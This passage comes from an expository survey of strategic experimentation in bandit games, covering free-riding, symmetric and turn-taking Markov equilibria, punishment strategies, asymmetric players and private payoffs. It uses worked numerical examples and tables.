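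If both players follow the one-person rule and work until belief falls to 0.233, each gets 14.16. One of them can do better by stopping after 34 seconds, when belief has fallen to 0.334, and taking the safe payoff while her partner works alone for another 50 seconds. This raises her payoff to 14.36 and lowers his to 13.84. If he has a breakthrough in those 50 seconds, she learns of it at once and returns to the project. The one-person rule is therefore not an equilibrium for two players, even though it is the best plan for a player working alone. Hörner and Skrzypacz trace the temptation to stop early to the range between the one-person stopping belief and the myopic belief, where the only reason to work is to learn, and a player can learn from her partner's work instead.

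### Why no Markov perfect equilibrium is efficient

In a Markov perfect equilibrium each player's action depends only on the current shared belief, and nobody can gain by changing her plan at any belief. The joint optimum requires everyone to work above p∗N and nobody to work below it. To see whether an equilibrium can reach it, we only need to check whether a player would want to follow that plan if all the others did.

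Just above p∗N, the joint plan requires her to work along with the N − 1 others. By the rule for best responses, she will do so only if her payoff is at least s + (N − 1)(s − gp). As belief falls towards p∗N, her payoff under the joint plan falls towards s because the search is about to end, but s − gp stays above zero because p∗N is below the myopic belief. Close enough to p∗N, her payoff is therefore below the required level, and she prefers the safe arm. The joint plan is therefore not an equilibrium for any N above 1, whatever the payoffs, the arrival rate or the discount rate.

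Keller and colleagues explain the intuition with the last experiment. At p∗N the group is indifferent, so the benefit of an experiment to one player equals 1/N of its cost. A player who has to bear the whole cost will therefore refuse. At a belief of 0.2 in the example, one more second of experimenting costs 5 points and is worth 3.6 to each of two players. Together they gain 7.2, so they should continue, but neither wants to run the experiment.

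If both players intended to follow the joint plan, each would also want to stop working once belief fell below about 0.337, more than twice the belief at which the pair should stop. At a belief of 0.3, for instance, the joint plan is worth 11.07 to each player, but a player whose partner is fully active works only if her payoff is at least 12.5.

### The symmetric equilibrium

Suppose that all players use the same plan in equilibrium, which seems natural when nothing distinguishes them. The plan cannot always call for either full effort or none, because at some beliefs between the one-person stopping belief and the myopic belief, a player would want to rest if everyone else worked and to work if everyone else rested. At these beliefs, each player must divide her resource between the arms, and the others' effort must be just high enough to make her indifferent between them.

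Indifference means b = c. Writing this out gives a differential equation for the payoff in the range where players use both arms:

λp(1 − p)u′(p) + λp u(p) = (r + λ)gp − rs.

To solve the equation, we need the belief q at which the payoff falls to s and work ends. Substituting u(q) = s gives the same condition as in the smooth-pasting argument, that the slope at q has the same sign as a lone person's net gain from one more instant of work. This gain is negative below p∗₁. The slope at q cannot be negative, because the payoff just above q would then be less than s, which every player can guarantee herself. So q is not below p∗₁. It cannot be above p∗₁ either, because a player can always ignore the others and follow the one-person plan, which is worth more than s at every belief above p∗₁. So q = p∗₁, and the slope there is zero.

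This argument does not depend on N, so any number of people stop at the same belief as one person working alone and, by the lemma, do the same total amount of work. In the example, that total is 119 seconds.

The payoff in the range with both arms is then

W(p) = s + (rs/λ) × {(p − p∗₁)/p∗₁ − (1 − p) ln[odds at p / odds at p∗₁]},

and since an indifferent player's payoff is s + M(s − gp), with M = (N − 1)k, each player's effort is

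k(p) = [W(p) − s] / [(N − 1)(s − gp)].

The share of effort each player puts into the project rises with the belief that the project is good. It reaches 1 at an upper cut-off below s/g and stays there for higher beliefs. Keller and colleagues prove that this strategy gives the only symmetric Markov perfect equilibrium.

For two players in the example the upper cut-off is 0.354. Starting from a prior of 0.5, both work fully for about 30 seconds, and if neither has had a breakthrough by then, they begin to hold back. Their effort drops fast:

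| Belief | Effort of each player | Time for the pair to get there | Time for one person alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.354 | 100% | 30 seconds | 60 seconds |
| 0.30 | 16% | 66 seconds | 85 seconds |
| 0.25 | 0.8% | about 460 seconds | 110 seconds |
| 0.24 | 0.14% | about 1,300 seconds | 115 seconds |
| 0.2326 | 0 | never | 119 seconds |

After about a minute and a half without success, two people have together done less work than one person would have done alone in the same time. From then on, the project advances more slowly with two people than with one.

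They are still better off than they would be alone, because they spend most of that time earning the safe payoff. Each expects 13.89 points per second at the start, about halfway between 13.51 for a person alone and 14.29 at the joint optimum. If both worked fully down to 0.233, each would get 14.16, so about a third of the 0.40 shortfall from the joint optimum comes from stopping early and two thirds from working slowly.

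### Why the search never quite ends

The last row of the table holds for any numbers. Near p∗₁ the payoff W leaves the level s with a slope of zero, so its distance from s grows with the square of the distance from p∗₁. Effort is proportional to W − s, while the cost s − gp hardly changes there, so effort also shrinks with the square of that distance. Let x = p − p∗₁. Belief falls in proportion to total effort, which gives, for small x,

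dx/dt = −Ax², and therefore 1/x(t) = 1/x(0) + At,

with A = [N/(N − 1)] × rs/[2p∗₁(s − gp∗₁)]. The quantity 1/x grows at a steady rate and is finite at every date, so x is never zero. Each halving of the remaining distance takes twice as long as the one before. With two players in the example, A is about 0.086 per second. From a belief of 0.24 the next halving takes around 26 minutes and the one after that around 52.

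The total amount of work is still finite. By the time belief falls to 0.25, the pair has put in 110 of its 119 seconds of work. It spreads the remaining nine or so over the rest of time, whereas a single person would finish them in nine seconds. If no breakthrough comes, the players never abandon the project, but they give it little attention from then on.

How much this matters depends on the discount rate. If r represents the risk that the opportunity ends, the opportunity has only about a 2% chance of lasting 460 seconds, so few pairs would reach a belief of 0.25. An observer would see the pair work together for half a minute, cut back quickly over the next half minute, and then do almost no work.

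With no discounting at all, the slowdown can make the players' losses infinite. Keller and Rady (2020), in *Undiscounted Bandit Games*, study players who care equally about all dates and minimise their total shortfall from what a fully informed person would earn. If the project is bad, their effort falls quickly as belief sinks towards zero, but the work they still do costs them something, and belief converges so slowly that the expected shortfall grows without limit. The problem has a sensible solution only if the players also receive a small stream of free information that keeps belief moving when nobody works. With that addition, effort in the middle range is

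k = (I − k₀)/(N − 1), where I = p(g − s)/(s − gp)

for the exponential bandit and k₀ is the strength of the free information. The ratio I compares what a player would gain on average from knowing the truth with what it costs her to use the project now. As in the discounted game, the beliefs at which nobody works are the same for every N.

### What more players add

In the formula for k(p), the combined effort of a player's N − 1 partners does not depend on N, because it must be exactly enough to keep her indifferent. Total effort is N/(N − 1) times this amount, so it falls as the group grows. At a belief of 0.3, two players together put in 32% of one person's full effort, three put in 24% and ten put in 18%.

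A bigger group does work faster at the start, when everyone still works fully. But the upper cut-off also rises with N, so this phase ends sooner:

| Players | Upper cut-off | End of full effort | Payoff in equilibrium | Payoff at joint optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.354 | 30 seconds | 13.89 | 14.29 |
| 3 | 0.371 | 18 seconds | 14.01 | 14.79 |
| 10 | 0.392 | 4 seconds | 14.16 | 16.10 |
| Without limit | 0.400 | at once | 14.21 | 17.50 |

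The last row gives the limits of the payoffs as N grows. A very large cooperative group learns almost immediately whether the project is good, so each member gets what a fully informed person would get. In equilibrium, a very large group learns this fast only until its belief has fallen from 0.5 to the myopic belief of 0.4. Above 0.4 the project is expected to pay more than the safe arm, so nobody gives up current payoff by experimenting. Below 0.4 experimenting does require giving up current payoff, and a group of any size makes very little progress. A hundredth member adds almost nothing in equilibrium, although she would still be useful in a cooperative group.

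The stopping belief doesn't depend on the assumption that players all behave alike or can divide their effort finely. Renault and colleagues look at two players who take turns choosing an arm, in separate trials whose results both can see. Maximizing the pair's joint payoff is the same problem as that of one person who chooses twice as often and discounts half as much between choices. This person would make at least as many trials before giving up as one player alone. Yet in every Nash equilibrium (every pair of plans in which neither player can gain by changing her own), the two players together make exactly as many failed trials as one player would have made alone. The equilibria differ only in who makes the trials and when.

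The reason is that a run of failures must have a last trial. Each failure lowers belief by a definite step, and at a low enough belief a trial isn't worth making even if it could reveal everything. Whoever makes the last trial knows that nobody else will try again if it fails. She therefore expects no further help from the others, and makes the trial only if she would make it alone. Heidhues, Rady and Strack (2015), in an earlier paper also called *Strategic Experimentation with Private Payoffs*, found the same stopping belief when results are public, even if the players can coordinate through a mediator. In continuous time there need not be a last trial, so players who alternate in ever shorter turns can keep experimenting at beliefs below p∗₁.

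### Why other players do not encourage a pioneer

In the symmetric equilibrium, having partners never leads a player to keep experimenting below p∗₁, the belief at which a lone player is indifferent between continuing and stopping. One might expect partners to give her an extra reason to continue, because good news from her would bring them back to work and she could then learn from their results. Bolton and Harris found this encouragement effect in their noisy model, where the prospect of others' future work leads a player to do more now.

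Keller and Rady (2010), in *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, give two conditions for the encouragement effect. The pioneer's experiments must make the others more likely to experiment later, and their later experiments must be valuable to her. In the exponential bandit, only a breakthrough can bring the others back, since every moment without one makes them more pessimistic. But a breakthrough proves that the project is good, so she has nothing left to learn from the others when they return. She will earn an average of 25 points per second whether they join her or not.

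At a belief of 0.22, a player who works one more second gives up 4.5 points for a chance of a breakthrough, and that chance is worth 3.96 points. Both numbers are the same however many partners she has. The encouragement effect requires a success that raises hopes without settling whether the project is good, so that the player who experimented first can still use what the others learn afterwards.

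## Taking turns and strategies that depend on history

The symmetric equilibrium is slow because both players hold back at the same time. They could avoid this if one worked fully while the other rested. Keller and colleagues call an equilibrium simple if every player always puts the whole resource on one arm or the other. When the players are identical, there is no simple Markov perfect equilibrium in which each player works above a cut-off and rests below it, with one player's cut-off higher than the other's.

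### Why the players cannot both use a cut-off

Suppose one player, Ben, works until the belief falls to p∗₁ (0.233 in the example), and the other, Ann, stops earlier. Ann's best reply, as calculated above, is to stop when the belief reaches 0.334 and let Ben work alone for the last 50 seconds.

At a belief of 0.334, Ann's payoff is 11.65 points per second and Ben's is 10.74, because both will get the same news but only Ben will work for it. A player whose partner is working wants to work too only if her own payoff is at least s + (s − gp), which is 11.65 at this belief. Ann's payoff just reaches that level, but Ben's is far below it. At beliefs slightly above 0.334, where Ann is still working, Ben would therefore rather rest, so his cut-off plan is not a best reply to hers.

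The reason is that Ann and Ben face different next stages. Work without a breakthrough lowers belief and so brings the next stage closer. Ann is willing to hurry towards it because she will then get a free ride, whereas Ben will have to work alone at a loss for 50 seconds. Moving Ann's cut-off doesn't help, because only 0.334 is a best reply to Ben's plan. Keller and Rady find that cut-offs also fail when a bad project occasionally pays.

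### Building an equilibrium from the end

We can find an equilibrium by starting at the lowest belief and moving up. If the players switch arms only finitely often, one of them, say Ben, must be the last to experiment. Nobody will experiment after him, so he faces the same choice as a person alone and stops at p∗₁.

Just above p∗₁, Ben works and Ann rests. Ben's payoff is the value function of a person working alone. Ann earns s until he has a breakthrough and g afterwards, so if he is going to work for another T seconds, her payoff is

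s + p(g − s) × [λ/(r + λ)] × (1 − e^(−(r+λ)T)).

Her payoff rises faster with belief than his does, and it reaches s + (s − gp) at a belief of 0.334. At that belief, T is 50.4 seconds and both payoffs in the comparison are 11.65.

When the belief is above 0.334, Ann wants to work whatever Ben does. Ben's payoff is still too low for him to join her, so the two swap roles, and Ann works while Ben does not. Because she now runs the experiments, his payoff rises more steeply with the belief, and above 0.355 it is high enough that both work.

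Starting from a prior of 0.5, the players go through these stages in the opposite order:

| Belief | Seconds without a breakthrough | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 to 0.355 | 0 to 30 | works | works |
| 0.355 to 0.334 | 30 to 39 | works | rests |
| 0.334 to 0.233 | 39 to 90 | rests | works |
| Below 0.233 | from 90 | rests | rests |

Ben stops, starts again and then stops for good, so a single cut-off cannot describe his strategy. If there is no breakthrough, he works for 80 seconds and Ann for 39. At the start, Ann expects 14.29 points per second, about as much as each player would get at the joint optimum. Ben expects 13.85, slightly less than the 13.89 he would get in the symmetric equilibrium. Nothing in the model determines which of two identical players will be Ann, so each has a reason to hold out for her role.

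### Sharing the work more evenly

Ann and Ben could also swap roles several times on the way down to p∗₁. As long as both payoffs lie between s and s + (s − gp), each player's best reply is to rest when the other works and work when the other rests, so any division of the turns in this range is consistent with equilibrium.

Keller and colleagues prove that the players stop experimenting at p∗₁ in every simple equilibrium with finitely many switches. By the lemma on the amount of experimentation, the players therefore do the same total work in all of these equilibria, 119 seconds in the example, and differ only in how fast they do it.

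Dividing the turns more evenly speeds up the work. The player with the lower payoff delays joint work, and sharing the turns raises that payoff. In the most unequal equilibrium, the pair works together until belief falls to 0.355. If Ann and Ben alternated so quickly that their payoffs were practically equal, they would work together until it fell to 0.346. They would finish after about 88 seconds instead of 90, and their average payoff would be 14.08 instead of 14.07.

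This gain is tiny. In the example, dividing the turns equally affects fairness much more than total payoffs. It raises Ben's payoff from 13.85 to 14.08, mostly at Ann's expense.

With more players the pattern is more complicated, because the number at work falls one by one from N to zero. In the most unequal equilibrium for three players, all three work at first. As belief falls, the pair at work changes from players 2 and 3 to players 1 and 3, then to 1 and 2, and then back to 2 and 3. Finally, player 1 works alone until belief reaches p∗₁. Keller and colleagues rank such equilibria by the beliefs at which the number of workers drops. An equilibrium has a higher total payoff than another if at least one of these beliefs is lower and none is higher. The ranking is only partial, since one equilibrium may keep three players at work for longer than another but two for less time.

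All these equilibria have a higher average payoff than the symmetric one at every belief above p∗₁ up to the level where the symmetric equilibrium reaches full effort (0.354 for two players in the example). At a belief of 0.3, two players in the symmetric equilibrium together put in 32% of one person's full effort, while players who take turns put in 100%. The average is also higher at the prior of 0.5, by about 0.18 points per second. These are averages, so they are consistent with Ben's small loss. If the players switch roles often enough, both do better than in the symmetric equilibrium, except at beliefs very close to p∗₁.

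### When nobody is the last to work

The search stops at p∗₁ in these equilibria because somebody has to go last. Keller and colleagues show that in continuous time there need not be a last turn. The players can take shorter and shorter turns, fitting infinitely many into a finite time, so that every turn is followed by somebody else's.

At a belief of 0.2, neither player would give up 5 points for a second of work, because it is worth only 3.6 points to her. But if they alternate, each gives up 5 points for every two seconds of work and receives information worth 7.2 points. Both gain from alternating at any belief above the joint stopping belief of 0.164.

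Ann doesn't skip her turn because Ben won't start his until she has done enough work to lower the belief. If she doesn't work, the belief stays where it is, and Ben plans to rest at that belief. The players therefore need no separate threat. In models where people contribute bit by bit to a public good, they usually keep contributing because everyone else will stop if one person does. Ann's turn must be short compared with what she gains from later turns, which is why the turns shrink. In the construction of Keller and colleagues, a player about to start a turn has a payoff of exactly s, the same as from giving up.

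The players can use this method to bring the stopping belief as close as they like to the joint optimum, but they still reach it too slowly because only one of them works at a time once belief is low. With evenly shared turns and a stopping belief close to 0.164, the pair in the example would work together for about 33 seconds and then alternate for another 97. At the joint optimum, they would do the same total work in 81 seconds. Their average payoff would be about 14.19 with alternation, compared with 14.29 at the joint optimum.

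These equilibria are probably a poor guide to real behaviour, because they depend on turns with no minimum length. If every turn must last at least some fixed time, however short, there is again a last worthwhile trial, and whoever makes it behaves as they would alone. Hörner, Klein and Rady (2018), in *Strongly Symmetric Equilibria in Bandit Games*, conclude that the equilibria with infinitely many switches have no counterpart in discrete time. *Sharing Credit for Joint Research* (2023) excludes them from its analysis for this reason.

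### When players can respond to what others did

In all the equilibria so far, each player's action depends only on the current belief. If Ann rests when she was supposed to work, Ben cannot punish her for it later, because his plan does not depend on who did what. Without this restriction, the players can agree to work together and to respond if somebody stops.

Hörner and colleagues study such agreements as perfect Bayesian equilibria, in which a plan may depend on the whole history and must be a best reply after every history. They let players change arms only at fixed intervals and then shrink the interval towards zero, because immediate reactions are hard to define in continuous time. The best equilibria resemble a grim trigger, in which players cooperate until somebody defects and then stop cooperating.

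In most of the games that Hörner and colleagues study, play has a normal phase and a punishment phase. In the normal phase, everybody works until the belief that the project is good falls to a low level. If one player rests too early, play moves to the punishment phase, where everybody rests unless they are almost certain that the project is good. A public random draw determines when they return to the normal phase. All players, including the one who rested too early, follow the same rule after every history. Hörner and colleagues prove that less symmetric arrangements cannot raise the average payoff further as the interval shrinks.

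The threat can make a selfish player act like a planner. If everyone stops experimenting when she does, she compares the cost of one experiment with the information from N experiments, which is the comparison that determines the joint optimum. But the threat works only if the others really would stop, even if good news arrived in the meantime, and if she would lose enough when all experimentation stopped.

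### What Brownian noise contributes

When payoffs include informative Brownian noise, as in the model of Bolton and Harris, both requirements hold. The players can then come as close as they like to the joint optimum if they can react quickly enough.

To see why, suppose belief is just above the point where the group should stop, and a player considers resting for a short time Δ. She saves an amount proportional to Δ. Brownian noise moves belief up about as often as down, typically by an amount proportional to the square root of Δ, which is much larger than Δ when Δ is small. Belief therefore always has a fair chance of soon rising into the range where the group would have kept working, and she loses this prospect if her rest has triggered the punishment. The expected loss shrinks more slowly than Δ, so for a short enough rest it exceeds the saving.

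The punishment is also credible. Good news raises the belief only slightly and leaves it below p∗₁, so each player prefers to rest if the others do.

With lump sums alone, the chance of a lump sum during Δ is proportional to Δ, so the saving and the expected loss shrink at the same rate, and the outcome depends on how much one lump sum reveals. Hörner and colleagues show that, if bad projects also pay lump sums, the joint optimum is attainable in the limit exactly when a lump sum at the joint stopping belief raises the belief no higher than p∗₁. Otherwise a lump sum makes even a punished player optimistic enough to work on her own, which weakens the threat.

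In one of their numerical examples, there are five players, and a good arm pays five times as often as a bad one. The joint stopping belief is 0.27. One lump sum there would raise belief to about 0.65, well above the one-person stopping belief of 0.455, so no equilibrium achieves the joint optimum. In the best equilibrium, everybody still works until belief falls to 0.399, while work in the symmetric Markov equilibrium ends at 0.450.

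### The best equilibrium for the exponential bandit

In the exponential bandit, a success proves that the project is good, which is the least favourable case for threats. Suppose the players have agreed to work until their belief falls to some level, and consider the last moment before it does. If nobody succeeds, everyone is about to stop anyway, so the others have no future work to withhold as punishment. If somebody succeeds, everyone will use the project for ever, and no threat to do otherwise is credible. A player who rests at this moment therefore loses only her own chance of a breakthrough. She faces the same choice as a person working alone, so nobody will work at beliefs below p∗₁.

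While the belief is above p∗₁, players can still punish resting by withholding future work. At a belief of 0.3 in the example, each of two players expects 10.80 points per second if both keep working until the belief falls to p∗₁. The harshest punishment leaves a player with the 10.36 points per second she could get alone. The difference is worth about 53 points today, whereas resting for one second saves only 2.5 points.

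Hörner and colleagues prove that cooperation does not unravel from the end. The risk is that a player might rest close to p∗₁, where little future work remains. If the others expect this, they have less reason to work slightly earlier, and so on at higher beliefs. But very close to p∗₁, the game with short intervals has two symmetric equilibria in which players randomise between the arms, and which one they play can depend on who kept to the agreement. That is enough to support full effort at higher beliefs, and the range of beliefs in which they randomise vanishes as the intervals shrink.

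In the limit, the best equilibrium is therefore for everybody to work fully until belief reaches p∗₁ and then stop. In the example, two players work together for 59.7 seconds, whereas at the joint optimum they would work for 81 seconds.

| Arrangement for two players | Work ends after | Total work | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric Markov equilibrium | never | 119 seconds | 13.89 |
| One swap of roles below joint work | 90 seconds | 119 seconds | 14.07 |
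| Very frequent, equal turns | 88 seconds | 119 seconds | 14.08 |
| Best history-dependent equilibrium | 59.7 seconds | 119 seconds | 14.16 |
| Infinitely many turns, close to the joint stopping belief | 130 seconds | 163 seconds | 14.19 |
| Joint optimum | 81 seconds | 163 seconds | 14.29 |

A Markov equilibrium with infinitely many turns gives a slightly higher payoff than the best history-dependent one, even though Markov plans are a special case of history-dependent plans, because the two payoffs come from different games. The first requires true continuous time, and the second is the limit of games with short intervals, in which nobody works below p∗₁.

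### Is free-riding a property of the game?

Hörner and colleagues conclude that the inefficiency in these models comes from the solution concept, which restricts players to Markov plans. This is convincing for games with Brownian noise, where dropping the restriction removes the whole loss, but only partly true for the exponential bandit. There, threats can eliminate the slow work that causes about two thirds of the symmetric equilibrium's shortfall in the example. They cannot prevent the early stopping that causes the rest, because a breakthrough settles for everyone whether the project is good.

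There are also reasons to doubt that players would carry out the threats. After somebody breaks the agreement, the punishment hurts everyone, including those who kept to it, so they would all gain by forgiving and going back to work. The result also requires short reaction times, and Hörner and colleagues warn that dividing time into intervals differently might change the predictions. But the best equilibrium is easy to follow, since each player uses the same cut-off as someone playing alone. Hoelzemann and Klein (2021), in *Bandits in the lab*, thought people might settle on it for that reason, but their subjects behaved more like players who take turns.

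The result shows that free-riding is not inevitable just because information is a public good. To predict slow joint research, one also needs a reason why the researchers cannot respond to each other's effort. For example, they might be unable to observe it, or might react only after a long delay.

### Players of unequal ability

Identical players have to settle who will go last, but if one player is better at the work, the model determines the order. In *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric players*, Das, Klein and Schmid (2019) return to Markov equilibria and give two players different arrival rates on a good project. Both players receive lump sums of the same size, so the faster player earns more from a good project.

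The faster player has the lower one-person stopping belief, and in every Markov equilibrium she is the last to work and stops at that belief. The total experimentation, with each player's time weighted by their arrival rate, is therefore again the same in all these equilibria.

If the players' abilities differ enough, there is again an equilibrium in which both use a simple cut-off. The slower player rests first, and the faster one carries on alone. Identical players had no such equilibrium because Ben wanted to rest while Ann was working. But a slow partner provides little information, so the faster player has less reason to wait for it. If her partner's arrival rate is a fraction a of hers, she is willing to work alongside him once her payoff reaches s + a(s − gp), which is lower the slower he is. The slower player benefits so much from her work that he needs a higher payoff before he joins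 in.

In the running example, a small difference in speed is enough for a cut-off equilibrium to exist, although identical players have none. If the faster player's mean wait stays at 100 seconds and only the other's arrival rate is reduced, the condition of Das and colleagues is met when the slower player's rate is at most about 94% of the faster player's. (It must also be above 40%, or even a good project would give him a lower payoff than the safe arm.) At 90%, both work for about 27 seconds from a prior of 0.5. The slower player then stops at a belief of 0.372, although alone he would have continued to 0.278, and the faster one works for another 67 seconds.

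Turn-taking equilibria also exist when abilities differ, but there is less reason to prefer them. If a cut-off equilibrium exists, it has the highest total payoff of all the Markov equilibria. When the slower player takes a turn alone, he replaces someone who would have learned faster. He also free-rides less, which lowers his payoff and makes him join the work only at higher beliefs. When abilities are close but not equal, extra turns can lengthen the stage of joint work but slow down the stage of solo work, so their overall effect is unclear.

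Taking turns can lead the slower player to work at beliefs where he would have given up alone, because his failures bring the faster player's turn closer. Das and colleagues call this encouragement, but it works differently from the encouragement effect of Bolton and Harris, where a pioneer hopes that good news will lead the others to experiment again.

Das and colleagues suggest an application to oil exploration. They expect larger differences in drilling technology between multinational and local companies in developing countries, so they predict that small local companies there will more often wait for a multinational to strike oil before they enter. However, if a small difference is enough for the cut-off equilibrium, as in the example, companies in rich countries may also differ enough, which would weaken the prediction.

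The cut-off equilibrium also exists if the players differ enough only in how fast they learn, or only in what a good project pays them. Das, Klein and Schmid (2024), in *Strategic experimentation with asymmetric safe options*, find the same for differences in the safe payoff. The player with the higher safe payoff experiments less. They offer this as one explanation of why innovations often come from start-ups instead of established market leaders.

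Cut-offs also return if exactly one of the players' projects is good. Klein and Rady, in *Negatively Correlated Bandits*, show that all Markov equilibria then consist of cut-off plans. Failure on one project is good news about the other, so a player who watches her rival fail becomes more willing to work on her own project.

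## When news is less clear or results are hidden

In the games so far, one success proves that the project is good, and everybody sees it. But in many drug trials, one success doesn't prove that the drug works, and an oil company may keep its test results secret. Both changes affect how long people try before giving up, and secrecy sometimes makes them try for longer.

### When a bad project sometimes pays

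Keller and Rady let bad projects pay lump sums too, but less often than good ones. Lump sums arrive at rate λ₁ on a good project and λ₀ on a bad one. They have the same mean h on both, and the safe payoff s lies between the average payoffs λ₀h and λ₁h.

While no success arrives, the log-odds still fall, but now at the rate K(λ₁ − λ₀), because a bad project would probably have produced some successes in that time too. A success multiplies the odds by λ₁/λ₀. Belief jumps up but never reaches 1, so later successes and failures still matter.

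Suppose that a bad project in the running example succeeds once every 500 seconds on average, instead of never. It then earns an average of 5 points per second, and each success multiplies the odds that the project is good by five. With a prior of 0.5, a person working alone should stop after 210 seconds without a success, and each success extends this deadline by 201 seconds. A bad project succeeds too rarely to keep extending the deadline, so the person always abandons it eventually. A good project succeeds every 100 seconds on average, so the person may continue it forever, although an unlucky start can still lead them to abandon it.

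The stopping belief for N people who maximise their joint payoff is again easiest to write in odds:

odds at p∗N = [(s − λ₀h)/(λ₁h − s)] × μ/(μ + 1),

where μ is the positive solution of

r/N + λ₀ − μ(λ₁ − λ₀) = λ₀(λ₀/λ₁)^μ.

The first factor is the odds at the myopic belief. If λ₀ is zero, μ equals r/(Nλ₁) and the formula reduces to the one for the exponential bandit. With λ₀ at 1/500, one person stops at a belief of 0.157 and a cooperating pair at 0.120, compared with 0.233 and 0.164 when λ₀ is zero. Both thresholds are lower because a bad project now yields something, so trying it sacrifices less and the myopic belief falls from 0.40 to 0.25. The less informative news partly offsets this. One person now stops when the odds fall to 56% of the myopic odds, compared with 45% when news is conclusive.

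### Why others now encourage a pioneer

An inconclusive success can produce the encouragement effect because it leads the other players to resume experimenting while the player who had it can still learn from them. Keller and Rady prove that the effect occurs in every Markov perfect equilibrium of their model, with at least one player experimenting at some beliefs below p∗₁.

The proof that players don't all stop at p∗₁ is by contradiction. If they did, one more experiment there could not be worth more to a player in a group than to a person alone, so a success would have to leave both equally well off. But after a success, the player in the group also learns from her partners' experiments, which makes her better off than the person alone.

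The theorem doesn't specify the size of the effect, which is small in the example. In the symmetric equilibrium, the two players stop working at a belief of 0.155 instead of 0.157, a change of only about a twentieth of the distance from 0.157 to the joint optimum.

This is because a success in the example raises belief from 0.157 to 0.48. At 0.48, the opportunity is worth 14.95 points per second to a player with a partner and 14.78 to a player alone. A partner's information adds little at that belief because the player will probably keep working for a long time anyway.

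### Continuous noisy payoffs

In the noisy model of Bolton and Harris, good news comes in much smaller steps. A little good news can lead partners to resume experimenting while belief is still near the stopping point, where information is most valuable.

The stopping odds have the same form as before, and only μ changes. If a good project pays g on average, a bad one pays nothing, and the noise has standard deviation σ over one unit of time, then μ is the positive solution of

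μ(μ + 1) = 2rσ²/(Ng²).

When g is 25 and σ is 250 points, a person alone stops at a belief of 0.238, close to the stopping belief in the original example. But two players in the symmetric equilibrium now continue until their belief falls to 0.224, almost a third of the way to the joint optimum.

| What the risky arm pays | One person stops | Two players, symmetric equilibrium | Two players, joint optimum |
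|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sums, only if good | 0.233 | 0.233 | 0.164 |
| Lump sums, a fifth as often if bad | 0.157 | 0.155 | 0.120 |
| Steady flow with Brownian noise | 0.238 | 0.224 | 0.190 |

Even with this help, the players stop too early, and in all three symmetric equilibria their work slows to almost nothing near the end. The encouragement effect also depends on discounting. Keller and Rady find free-riding but no encouragement in their paper on players who do not discount.

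Encouragement makes taking turns more attractive. When breakthroughs are inconclusive, Keller and Rady find equilibria with finitely many turns in which every player, including the last one to work, is better off than in the symmetric equilibrium. The players can also reward the last one to work by letting him free-ride more after a success. He then keeps working down to a lower belief, but the players stop working together at a higher one. Keller and Rady therefore suspect that no single equilibrium is best at all beliefs.

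### When the rare event is a breakdown

In the reverse case, news arrives as breakdowns instead of successes. Keller and Rady give the example of an old machine with a known running cost and a new one that may be more or less reliable. Time without a breakdown is a good sign about the new machine, so only a breakdown can give a reason to stop using it.

The simplest version mirrors the exponential bandit. A good new machine never breaks down, while a bad one does so at rate λ and costs g per unit of time on average, which is more than the old machine's cost s. The best plan is to use the new machine until its first breakdown, if it is worth trying at all. It is worth trying when the probability that it is bad is below

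s(r + λ)/(rg + λs).

If the numbers in the example are read as costs, the owner should try the new machine when the probability that it is good is above 0.405. Someone who ignored the value of information would require 0.60. The owner then keeps the machine until it fails, so there is no stopping time to calculate. If good machines also fail occasionally, one breakdown may not be enough reason to give the machine up.

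### When players see actions but not results

In the next model, successes are again conclusive, but players can see only whether the others are working. Renault, Solan and Vieille (2026), in *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs*, study two players, again called Ann and Ben, who take turns choosing between the project and a safe arm that pays nothing. A trial of the project costs c and, if the project is good, pays m with probability λ. Payoffs are discounted by a factor δ between a player's consecutive turns.

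A player who has had a success keeps working for ever. If Ann keeps working, Ben therefore cannot tell whether she has succeeded or is still experimenting. He gives some weight to a success, so he is at least as optimistic as he would be if he had seen her fail. Renault and colleagues prove that in every Nash equilibrium the players make at least as many trials as they would with public results. (This and the comparisons below count trials on a bad project, since on a good one a success may keep the players working for ever.)

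If the project is bad, Ann and Ben cannot both continue forever in equilibrium, each taking the other's persistence as a sign of success. If Ben became nearly certain that Ann would continue whatever her results, he would learn almost nothing from seeing her continue. His own failures would then lower his belief until he stopped.

### How a bluff keeps the search going

Ann can also exploit Ben's uncertainty. Suppose that a trial costs 1, a good project pays 4 in half of all trials, δ is 0.8 and the prior is 0.36. A person working alone would stop once their belief fell below 0.25. One failure lowers the belief to 0.22, so with public results there is exactly one trial.

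When results are private, a plan to stop after one failed trial gives Ann a reason to mislead Ben. Under this plan, she would try the project once and switch to the safe arm if she failed. Ben would then take a second trial as proof that she had succeeded, and would start working. After a failure, Ann could therefore try again to get him to start. She would run one more trial but get information from two, since she would learn his result from whether he carried on.

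This bluff pays if her belief is above what Renault and colleagues call the encouragement cut-off,

p̂ = c(1 − δ) / {c(1 − δ) + (λm − c)[1 − δ + λδ + λ(1 − λ)δ²]}.

The term λδ represents her own success, which she can use on her next turn. The term with δ² represents a success that only Ben has, which reaches her one turn later. Her belief of 0.22 is above p̂, which is 0.208 here, so she would bluff, and Ben could no longer treat a second trial as proof. The plan to stop after one trial therefore fails.

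At a prior of 0.34, each player makes one trial and stops if it fails. Ben is willing to make his trial even though he will soon learn Ann's result even if he doesn't make one. After failing, Ann has a belief of 0.205, just too low for her to bluff. With public results there would again be only one trial, while the joint optimum is two.

Private results therefore lead to the efficient number of trials here, but not the efficient payoff. The joint payoff per round is 0.242 when results are public and Ann makes the only trial, and 0.266 when results are private. Two trials with public results would give 0.280, because Ann would learn of Ben's success one round sooner. Ben would prefer the equilibrium with public results, in which Ann does all the experimenting.

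### Between the social optimum and twice as much

Renault and colleagues use the same cut-off to limit how far the number of trials can be from the optimum. Let N∗∗ be the number of trials that maximises the joint payoff when results are public. If the prior is above the one-person stopping belief, the players make between N∗∗ − 2 and 2N∗∗ trials in any pure equilibrium (one where players do not choose at random) that meets a condition on beliefs explained below.

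The lower limit holds because, if the players stopped while belief was still above p̂, the last one to experiment could gain by pretending to have succeeded. They must therefore make enough trials to bring belief down to p̂. That level is close to the joint optimum, because p̂ is set by comparing the cost of one trial with the value of two trials to one player, while the planner compares that cost with the value of one trial to two players. From p̂, at most two more failures bring belief below the planner's cut-off.

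The upper limit holds because nobody works at a belief below p̂. Each player sees their own failures, and these alone bring their belief below p̂ after at most N∗∗ trials, so two players can make at most 2N∗∗ trials between them. For some parameters their total comes arbitrarily close to this limit, because neither knows that the other has been failing too.

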